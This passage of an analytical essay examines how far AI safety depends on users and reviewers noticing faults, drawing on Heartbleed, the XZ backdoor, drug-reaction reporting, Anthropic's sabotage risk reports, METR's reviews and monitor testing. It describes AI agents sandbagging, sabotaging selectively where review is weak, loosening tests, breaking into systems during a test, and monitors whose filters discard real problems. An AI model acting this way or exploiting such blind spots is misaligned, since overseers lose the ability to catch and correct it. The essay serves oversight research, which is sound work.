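Raymond's users were also unusually good recipients. They cared enough about the software to learn how it worked, and many of them sent a fix along with the complaint. But Torvalds observed that the person who finds a problem often isn't the one who understands it, and he considered finding it the harder part. This is encouraging for recipients like the baker, who can report wrong totals without knowing anything about the code.

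The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that websites use to encrypt traffic. An attacker could send a computer a short message marked as much longer and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever else was in that computer's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that the flaw exposed 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections. The flaw was simple to understand, but two years passed after the faulty code's release in March 2012 before Neel Mehta of Google found it.

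Millions of people relied on OpenSSL, but very few of them read its code. According to The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), the project had a core team of four volunteers, and perhaps only two people had studied the faulty code before its release: the programmer who wrote it and the one who approved it. If each had a 6% chance of catching a fault, two independent readers would catch it only about 12% of the time. Everyone else received a program that worked, so they had nothing odd to report. Heartbleed is therefore good evidence against counting users as readers, though it is poor evidence against careful reading by many people, because that never happened. A Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently 12 days after Mehta, which suggests that specialists could find it once they looked.

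Heartbleed was not unusual in lasting so long. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack et al., 2022) estimates that security flaws in large open-source projects survive about four years on average, about two in the browser project Chromium and seven in OpenSSL. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has found yet. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites a finding that files edited by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as other files. But editing a file is different from checking it, and large, complicated files probably have both more editors and more mistakes.

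Some software flaws went unnoticed until a different kind of checker looked for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. If all those tests had the same blind spot, running five million of them was about as likely to catch the flaw as running one.

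The best example in recipients' favor is a backdoor that somebody hid in XZ, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems use. This concealed way into a system interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely, and was in the releases of late February and 9 March 2024. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that reading the project's public code revealed nothing wrong. Most of the malicious code was there, but it was disguised as compressed test files, and the script that activated it appeared only in the packages that people downloaded.

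Andres Freund noticed that logins on some computers were using too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to XZ and published the discovery on 29 March, before most Linux distributions had adopted the faulty versions. He was a recipient of the software and, by his own account, not a security researcher.

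A user, Freund, caught deliberate, skilful sabotage that a careful review of the public code would probably have missed. This supports Raymond's view that it helps to have many different people using a program for different purposes. But Freund caught it only because the backdoor had a side effect, a half-second delay, and he investigated the delay instead of putting up with it. The attacker had already revised the second release to remove some of the errors. If the backdoor had also been faster, Freund and every other user would have had less reason to look.

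### Finding a pattern in drug side effects

Drug safety monitoring is probably the closest example of a mature system of this kind. Trials are often too small to reveal a rare side effect, so regulators also collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients describe harm they suspect a drug caused. Like the baker, these people have other responsibilities.

They report very little. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. (The remaining 6% is a reporting rate, and it matches the detection rate used above only by coincidence.) Serious reactions also went mostly unreported, with a median of 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs and 95% in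 the hospital studies that looked at more serious reactions separately.

People under-report partly because they don't know what to report or why it matters. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, note that an earlier review found under-reporting to be strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If trained professionals with a dedicated reporting system report so few serious reactions, an AI developer should not expect customers with only a feedback button to report much.

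Regulators can still learn from the few reports they get by comparing them with what they would expect. In this invented example, a new drug has drawn 400 reports:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the new drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Reports about all other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injuries make up 1% of reports about other drugs, so we would expect about four among the 400 reports about the new drug. There are 20, five times as many. Statisticians call this ratio the proportional reporting ratio, and a high one gives regulators a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the drug caused the injuries. The method works despite heavy under-reporting, because the ratio is the same whether doctors report 6% of all reactions or every one. The method fails when people become more likely to report one combination of drug and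 reaction, for example after a news story about the new drug and liver injuries.

An AI developer could use the same method to see whether lost files make up an unusually large share of complaints about a new model. The developer can usually count how often people use each model, which is an advantage over a drug regulator. But patients generally know which drug they took, whereas the baker may not know an AI was involved. A drug also stays the same for years, while Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, which leaves little time for reports about any one version to accumulate.

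The comparison also can't reveal a fault that every product shares. If all chatbots flatter their users about equally, the rate of complaints about flattery will look normal for each of them.

### Small faults that repeat and severe acts that happen once

Spontaneous reporting works for drugs because a drug tends to harm many people in the same way. Let r be the chance that one occurrence of a fault produces a report that reaches someone who can act on it. If occurrences are independent, the first report comes on average at occurrence number 1/r. If each occurrence does harm h, the total harm by then is about

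h / r

In the illustrative figures for the invoicing software, 1.8% of faults led to a report, so the first report would come after about 56 faulty invoices. If each invoice is a few cents off, the customers lose a few dollars between them, and waiting for a complaint is a reasonable way to find the bug. But if each fault wipes out a company's records, about 56 companies lose theirs before the first report. Similarly, for regulators, a reporting rate of 6% would mean that the 20 reports of liver injury represented about 330 injured patients.

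If a fault happens only once, the developer will probably never receive a report, and any report it does receive may arrive after the damage. Having many recipients can prevent harm from a single act only if many of them are exposed to it before the harm occurs. The XZ backdoor met this condition because the software containing it had to spread before the attacker could make use of it, which gave a user several weeks to discover it by chance. An agent that hides a flaw in a widely used program may leave a similar interval. But an agent that emails a customer database to a stranger leaves no time to prevent the harm, and the stranger, who is probably the only recipient, may be glad to have the data and not report it.

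Catching a severe fault doesn't immediately end the danger. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited Heartbleed before it was announced, but attempts to exploit it began within 24 hours of the announcement. Two days after the announcement, 11% of the encrypted websites they scanned were still vulnerable.

An average detection rate is even less reassuring if an agent chooses when to misbehave. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to save their harmful advice for the few users who welcomed it. An agent that could similarly tell which reviewers read closely might be honest with them and sabotage only the others' work. Adding careful reviewers would then raise the average without making the agent more likely to be caught.

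## How far do AI developers and regulators rely on recipients?

AI companies now publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and some of the evidence comes from people who use those models. Lawmakers have also begun to require channels for reports and complaints. How useful this evidence and these channels are depends on how many problems go unreported, which is hard to find out.

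### The people in Anthropic's risk reports

In a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage that leads to a catastrophe, Anthropic (2025) listed the ways it watches a model in use, including several that rely on recipients. Employees report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button or an internal chat channel. People and AI models review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and an automated monitor reads most internal use of Claude Code. Outside users and researchers complain by email, in the app or on social media.

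Anthropic didn't consider any of these measures strong on its own, and called most of them preliminary or incomplete. Together, they made Anthropic reasonably confident of catching a model like Opus 4 if it attempted "a large number of actions strongly suggestive of sabotage". Repeated attempts are easier to catch than a single one. If people have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, independently of the others, they have a 92% chance of noticing at least one of 50, but they will probably miss a model that tries only once.

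The company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 relies on the same people and is franker about their limits:

| Channel | What Anthropic expects of it | The limits Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' informal reports | Staff routinely report surprising or worrying behaviour | It put "only modest effort" into testing how reliable these reports are, and some important kinds of problem might never reach it |
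| Human review of code | People review code before it enters shared codebases | The shared codebases hold only some of the research code |
| Outside users' complaints | Affected users would reveal a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents | It has no other monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside use |
| Follow-up by staff | Investigations would catch blatant misbehaviour | It hasn't tested how well they catch subtle misbehaviour, and it is less likely to investigate rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe |

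The approach in the third row relies most heavily on recipients. An automated monitor also checks some of what agents do inside Anthropic, but outside the company, Anthropic depends on users and researchers choosing to come forward. Its expectation is plausible for the incidents it has in mind, since a company that loses its records will probably complain loudly, but less plausible if the victim doesn't know that an AI was involved. The "significant fraction" it expects could also mean anything from a fifth to four fifths.

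That range affects how reassuring it is to hear of no incidents. Suppose a newly released model has a 5% chance of having a serious hidden problem. If such a problem would cause a publicly known incident within weeks half the time, a few weeks without one lowers the chance to 2.6%. If it would do so only one time in twenty, the chance falls only to 4.8%.

Anthropic's threat model also depends on people reading what models produce. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the whole company, describes two extremes. Catastrophic sabotage would be very unlikely if people were always heavily involved in reviewing and revising models' work, and the models couldn't reliably do complex technical work. It would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring, if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Companies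 move towards the second extreme whenever their staff stop reading closely, even if the written policy stays the same.

### One report may be enough

Anthropic has a good argument for relying on imperfect checkers. If someone catches a handful of unmistakable sabotage attempts, the company can withdraw the model, retrain it or watch it much more closely. It can then search for other attempts. Anthropic therefore expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts to sabotage its safety research would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe. It thinks researchers are especially likely to catch these attempts, because they usually work alongside the model and can see the commands it runs and what comes back. (The company also concedes that its employees' review of commands is weak.)

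The argument is weaker when no single act looks like sabotage. One of the eight dangers in the Opus 4.6 report is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing poor work. A model could write slow code, propose unpromising experiments or report the wrong cause for a bug, and do this slightly more often on safety research than elsewhere. A researcher who receives the slow code will probably fix it and move on. Anthropic rates monitoring and related safeguards as weak protection against sandbagging and two other dangers, and as moderate protection against the remaining five. Most of its confidence comes from its tests of the model's goals and from limits on the model's abilities.

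Anthropic similarly argues that if harmful instructions spread from one copy of a model to hundreds of others over a few days, at least one person would probably come across something strange. METR, which reviewed the report at Anthropic's invitation, accepted this argument for use inside the company but not outside it, where the same safeguards don't exist. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists this objection among those METR dropped after Anthropic revised the text.

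Anthropic has also set conditions for applying its reasoning to later models, including that at least 25 technical staff can see how a model behaves. The pooling model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how likely 25 people are to notice a fault. If each has a 6% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 79% if their chances are independent and 40% if they have a correlation of 0.2. If only one in ten of those who notice the fault reports it, the chance of at least one report is 14% in the independent case. These figures assume that all 25 people receive work containing the fault. Access to a model's output is a weaker condition, because someone with access may never look.

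The pilot report describes a problem that users were poorly placed to report. The most worrying new behaviour Anthropic found after Opus 4's release was a tendency to encourage people who seemed to have serious delusions. The model usually challenged the delusion at first, but became less reliable if the person kept insisting. A larger investigation with simulated users revealed this pattern. A real user in that position would probably think the conversation was going well.

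### What METR made of the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions in both reviews, but asked for better evidence that nothing had gone wrong. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and share them with reviewers. A company's claim to have found no worrying incidents is more convincing if it can show how hard it looked. METR also suggested testing automated monitors on incidents that people had identified.

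The second review relied more on public use. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This made the public's use of the model part of the safety case, which few users knew.

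Public use made up for some weaknesses in Anthropic's assessment. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better in them. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. Customers avoid the first weakness because they give the model real work, but a lack of reports from them is evidence only against problems they would have noticed. In January, an early version of the model had broken into real systems during a test. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed this, and the company discovered it only in August, five months after METR's review.

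METR recommended that Anthropic extend its automated monitoring of Claude Code from about 10% of activity to nearly all of it. It also recommended testing the company's reviewers by trying to get bad code past them. Anthropic had no measurement of how much its reviewers miss, and these tests would provide one.

### More monitoring in August

Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026. It covered the period to 15 July and raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic cited the recent break-ins by its models when it raised the rating, although it thought its arguments would probably still support "very low".

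Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability, according to the report quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Automated monitoring had grown considerably since February. These figures for internal use come from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and from Mowshowitz's summary of the August one:

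| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitors read | At least 10% of code edits and commands, for over 90% of employees | All output with written reasoning from the most common agent setups, for most employees, and a quarter of the potentially consequential steps in the most common coding setups |
| What people then read | About 20 transcripts a week | About 50 transcripts a week |

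A monitor can read far more than 25 staff can, but people still see very little of what it flags. In February the monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week, and other AI models filtered and summarised them before a researcher looked at any. Mowshowitz reports that the filter in the August system cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two tests it also threw out most of the real problems. A model that misbehaves often will still be caught eventually if the filter discards problems at random, but any kind of misbehaviour that the filter always discards could continue indefinitely.

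The August report also describes an AI model that reviews proposed code changes. Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code review. If that inference is correct, the point in the second row of the earlier table is much weaker than it was six months ago.

After finding the break-ins, Anthropic expanded its monitoring again, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. But the failures had already led people to question whether the company would notice a problem without outside help. Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

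Automated monitoring may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Checking a monitor against employees' reports

OpenAI has tried something close to METR's suggestion. In March 2026 it compared an automated monitor of its internal coding agents with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged everything employees had reported, as well as things they had not.

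This is useful evidence that the monitor misses little of what people find obvious, and that the reports were adding few new cases. Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, object that it shows little if employees catch only obvious cases. A monitor could catch everything employees report and still miss all the subtle misbehaviour.

A method that ecologists use to count animals makes the objection precise. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch 100, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 50 and find that 10 have marks. A fifth of the second catch was marked, so the first 100 were probably about a fifth of all the fish, which makes 500. This is called capture–recapture. In general, if the first search finds a cases, the second finds b, and m cases appear in both, then

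estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose a monitor flags 200 genuine cases of misbehaviour, employees report 20, and all 20 are among the 200. The estimated total is 200 × 20 / 20 = 200, which suggests that no cases were missed. If there were another 100 subtle cases that neither the monitor nor the employees could detect, the estimate would still be 200, because none of the three numbers in the formula would change.

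| Illustrative situation | Monitor | Employees | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses 50 cases that employees are just as likely to report as any others | 200 | 20 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| The monitor finds everything | 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Another 100 cases are invisible to both | 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 | 300 |

The company sees the same figures in the last two rows. In the last row, the monitor appears to have caught every case but has caught only two thirds of them.

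The method assumes that employees are no more likely to notice a case the monitor catches than any other case. That is reasonable for fish that mix freely in a lake, but much less so for misbehaviour, because an agent that deletes a folder is easy for both to notice, and one that slightly weakens a security check may be hard for both. Splitting the cases into obvious and subtle ones doesn't solve the problem, because if neither the monitor nor employees found any subtle cases, the formula for that group gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined.

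Twenty reports are also a small sample. Even if employees came across cases at random, a monitor that catches only 86% of cases would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20 that employees reported. The true total could then be around 233 instead of 200.

The comparison also needs the number of false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every session would match every employee report. It also needs to account for what happens to the flags, because if a filter discards one before anyone reads it, the monitor has technically caught the case but nobody at the company knows.

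Employees' reports are still useful for checking a monitor. If OpenAI's monitor had missed five of the 20, the company would have learned of a serious gap. A good result is less informative because it covers only the kinds of problems that employees report. To learn about other kinds, a company needs a search that doesn't depend on problems being obvious, such as having experts closely examine a random sample of agents' work.

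### Rules for reports and complaints

Regulators rely on recipients too, mostly by requiring companies to provide a way to report problems. The European Union's AI Act has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems at work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that those people can understand their limits, override them and stop them.

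The Act also names automation bias, and requires providers to make it possible for overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. This precaution is sensible but probably weak, because being aware of a bias doesn't reliably remove it. The radiologists and doctors in earlier experiments had plenty of warning that computers make mistakes. The Act generally goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because the second check of hospital medicines was rarely independent.

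These are the main European and Californian rules that depend on people noticing problems:

| Rule | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider and authorities about serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform, and report serious incidents | In practice, along with the other high-risk rules |
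| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority | Since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it monitor their most capable models after release and report serious incidents | The underlying duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
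| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, and the public can report them too | Since January 2026 |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. So most of the Act's duties on human oversight aren't yet in force.

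The code of practice is more relevant to the companies in this section, because it covers the models behind chatbots and coding agents. Its safety chapter gives examples of how to monitor a model after release, including collecting feedback from end users, providing anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, running bug bounties and watching public forums. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

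SB 53 uses the public as what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm. It requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public and developers to report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must keep them informed about what happens next. This helps with the last step between a fault and its correction, in which somebody has to act on the report.

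But the law has a high threshold. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The problem with the baker's invoices would fall far short of that. Her software probably isn't high-risk under the European Act either, so she would have to rely on the support desk. An agent's tendency to loosen tests might show up in thousands of small complaints like hers, and no one would have to report any of them to a regulator.

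### Collecting reports without counting the misses

The European and Californian rules contain several duties to collect reports of problems, but none requires a company to estimate its own detection or reporting rate. In the illustration at the start, a company heard about 18 of 1,000 faults. If it dealt properly with those reports, it could comply with these rules as fully as a company that heard about 900.

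The reporting deadlines also start only once a company knows about an incident. A provider under the AI Act normally has up to 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, and a developer under SB 53 has 15 days after discovering a critical one, with less time under both laws in the most urgent cases. A company that searches its records thoroughly will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, and may look less safe. The AI Act partly offsets this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to actively gather performance data, which should make it harder for them to wait for complaints.

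The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't require them to state how often the person overseeing a system corrects its errors, even though safety may depend on that. For example, if a hiring tool has a stated accuracy of 95%, 2% of decisions will still be wrong when the recruiter catches 60% of its mistakes, and 4.5% when the recruiter catches 10%.

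A rule requiring such figures would make companies run tests with planted errors or pay experts to recheck samples of work, and small companies might struggle to afford either. A rate measured on planted errors may also overstate how often recipients catch subtle ones. But regulators could commission studies of AI like those that measured under-reporting of drug side effects, without requiring every company to do its own.

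### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared the oversight they require with the evidence on what people can do. He concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight. They defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart.

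His second, more serious criticism is that a government agency can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily, and others find it harder to object, if the agency can say that a person reviews every decision. When the algorithm causes harm, people tend to blame the clerk who approved the decision instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that sold it. A rule meant to protect people can thus legitimise a system that should never have been used. Passi and Singh give a similar warning about users of AI agents.

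Weak oversight is better than none if an agency would have used an algorithm anyway. A clerk who corrects 10% of the algorithm's errors, for example, leaves fewer errors than there would be without the clerk. But if the promise of oversight persuaded the agency to buy the algorithm, the algorithm with its clerk should be compared with the older process, and might well be worse.

A better reply is that modern rules don't rely on oversight alone. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records, so a provider can't lawfully excuse a badly made system by pointing to the person overseeing it. The right to complain also seems less open to Green's objection than a mandatory approval step, because an approval is easily mistaken for evidence that somebody checked. Complaints mislead in a similar way only when a company treats their absence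 as proof of safety.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. He doesn't argue for removing people altogether. Applied to Anthropic's reports, his standard would require the company to show how often its staff and users report a serious problem when there is one. By its own account, Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find this out as of February 2026.

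## What makes recipients' checks more reliable?

An organisation that wants to meet Green's standard has to improve people's checks as well as measure them. It can work on any step between a fault and its correction: whether the fault is visible, whether someone notices it, whether they report it and whether anyone acts. Trials on noticing have had mixed results, and researchers have tested the other steps much less.

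### Making an agent's work visible

Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

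Reviewing an agent's work afterwards requires a log, and logs are long. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two U.S. presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The log came to 7,230 words, about half an hour of reading.

Showing recipients more can therefore lead them to notice fewer faults. In the illustration with 1,000 faults, 60% were visible, recipients noticed 30% of those, and the developer received 18 reports. If a full log made every fault visible and recipients still noticed 30%, the developer would receive 30 reports. But if the log was so tedious that they noticed only 15%, it would receive 15.

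Evidence helps most when it is quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out without the AI. The invoicing agent's pull request could have included the totals of ten old invoices before and after the change. The colleague could have compared them in a minute and might well have seen the rounding error. A separate program should produce this comparison because agents' accounts of their own work, as Passi and Singh warn, can be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

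Watching an agent while it works is harder, since people have to interpret its actions before it moves on. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few useful cues instead of everything. The laboratory's lead researcher, for example, checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so a glance reveals many mistakes, though not all. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine.

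A user can also prevent some faults by steering the agent (setting its instructions and limits before it starts). The engineer could easily have barred the invoicing agent from editing existing tests, but would have had to think of it beforehand. Such a ban also would not suit tasks that require changes to tests. Detailed instructions take an expert's time to write. In one small experiment at the laboratory, the agent did slightly better with them but cost more to run.

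Passi and Singh say overseers need four things: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, ways to intervene, and control. The agents they observed mostly offered ways to intervene and some control, but did less to provide the first two. A pause button isn't much use without them, because users can't tell when to press it. One reason for the gap is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

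### Planting faults for people to find

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding false threats to X-ray images of real bags. A screener who spots the gun or bomb learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these false threats. At many airports, screeners who miss too many have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

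Planted targets can also help people find real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 people searched screens of letters for rare targets. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens with planted targets and told people afterwards where each target was, people found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, up from 68.0%, with no significant rise in false alarms. The planted targets seem to counteract the prevalence effect by making targets feel less rare.

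In another of their experiments, however, the benefit was narrow. People searched for both a T and an O, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that plants slow code in pull requests may therefore train its reviewers to find slow code without making them any better at finding loosened tests.

Planting faults can also make it worthwhile for people to check. In the earlier example, a check was worth $5 to a reviewer and cost $15 of their time. Suppose the company plants a fault in one output in 20, and a reviewer who misses one must take retraining they would pay $500 to avoid. If a check has a 50% chance of finding the fault, it is worth another $12.50 (0.05 × 0.5 × $500), or $17.50 in total, so a self-interested reviewer now checks.

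Someone has to write believable faults and keep them from reaching customers. Unrealistic tests are a problem even at airports, which have used the method for years. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images, and the screeners judged 34% to be visibly flawed or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers learn to recognise the fakes, their scores will be a poor measure of how they handle real faults.

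Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their internal agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the regulator knows. Outside testers have planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden dangerous command tested paid outsiders instead. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch, since people who suspect a test behave differently.

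### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People could also form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China. Two of the three groups chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom situations, with an AI recommendation that was misleading half the time. One of these groups recorded an answer before seeing the recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation first.

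| Final answers | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. When the AI was misleading, people who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI, so judging first seems to have prevented most of the harm.

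Doctors gained less from judging cases before seeing the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and an assistant based on GPT-4. Doctors who saw the assistant's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first also took about a minute and a half longer per case.

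These results are fairly consistent, because Yan's AI was wrong half the time, while the doctors' assistant was at least as accurate as the doctors. If an AI with Yan's effects were wrong 10% of the time, people who judged first would be right 64.0% of the time overall, and the others 63.3%. An employer might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth the extra time, but a developer who wants to find the AI's errors should care more about the gap between 53.5% and 37.3%.

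Judging first also leaves a record. If a doctor writes down one diagnosis and then accepts a different one from the AI, the developer can see that the doctor and the AI disagreed and investigate, even though the doctor never complained. But the AI mustn't see the doctor's diagnosis before it has analysed the case itself. The assistant in Everett and colleagues' trial received the doctor's assessment along with the case, and seems to have been influenced by it despite instructions to analyse the case independently first.

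Before reading an agent's change, a code reviewer could predict what it should involve. Writing the whole change first would take too much work to make much sense. If the colleague had first listed the files that a faster invoice page ought to affect, the tax-rounding file and the edited test might have stood out among the fourteen.

Simpler ways of making people think have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance when they had said they trusted the AI highly. Telling people with low trust that the "AI is thinking" did not stop them from ignoring good advice. The choice of prompt can also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing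 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people examine an AI's plan. People overlooked errors least often with the "Assumptions" prompt and most often with "WhatIf". Pauses probably also lose their effect when repeated, as permission prompts did for Anthropic's testers.

### Sending people fewer, riskier items

Reviewers would have more time for each item if someone else decided which ones most needed their attention. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, studied 3.9 million edits that users of a programming website had proposed and other users had accepted or rejected, and trained a model to predict rejections. The 52.3% of edits that the model rated most likely to be rejected included 80.8% of the edits reviewers had rejected, and the top 14.6% included 41.7%.

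The engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint has 8 to 12 hours to review them, or about 3 minutes each. Reviewing only the riskiest 14.6% would leave 29, with 17 to 25 minutes for each. If the model were equally good at finding risky code, those 29 would contain 41.7% of the faults, and a careful reading that caught 80% of those would find a third of all faults. Skimming all 200 would be better only if it caught more than a third. The engineer would also see faults nearly three times as often, which should slightly reduce the prevalence effect.

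These edits came from people, and the model predicts rejection, which doesn't always mean an edit was faulty. In a sample of 690 rejected edits, only about a quarter introduced something incorrect or harmful, while over a third just made minor formatting changes. The best single predictor of rejection was how often reviewers had accepted the same user's earlier edits. A similar model for agents would probably give low risk scores to an agent with a long record of merges, and nobody would then check whether those scores were still accurate. To check them, reviewers also need to see some low-risk items chosen at random.

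### Using AI to help people review

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read everything, but they miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three models review 90 code changes written by agents. All the changes had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels found that 55 were wrong.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
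|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The reviews cost about four cents each on average, and the models rejected sound changes about 9% of the time. The table may be too harsh, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. (Two of the three authors work for a company that makes a tool with an AI reviewer, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.)

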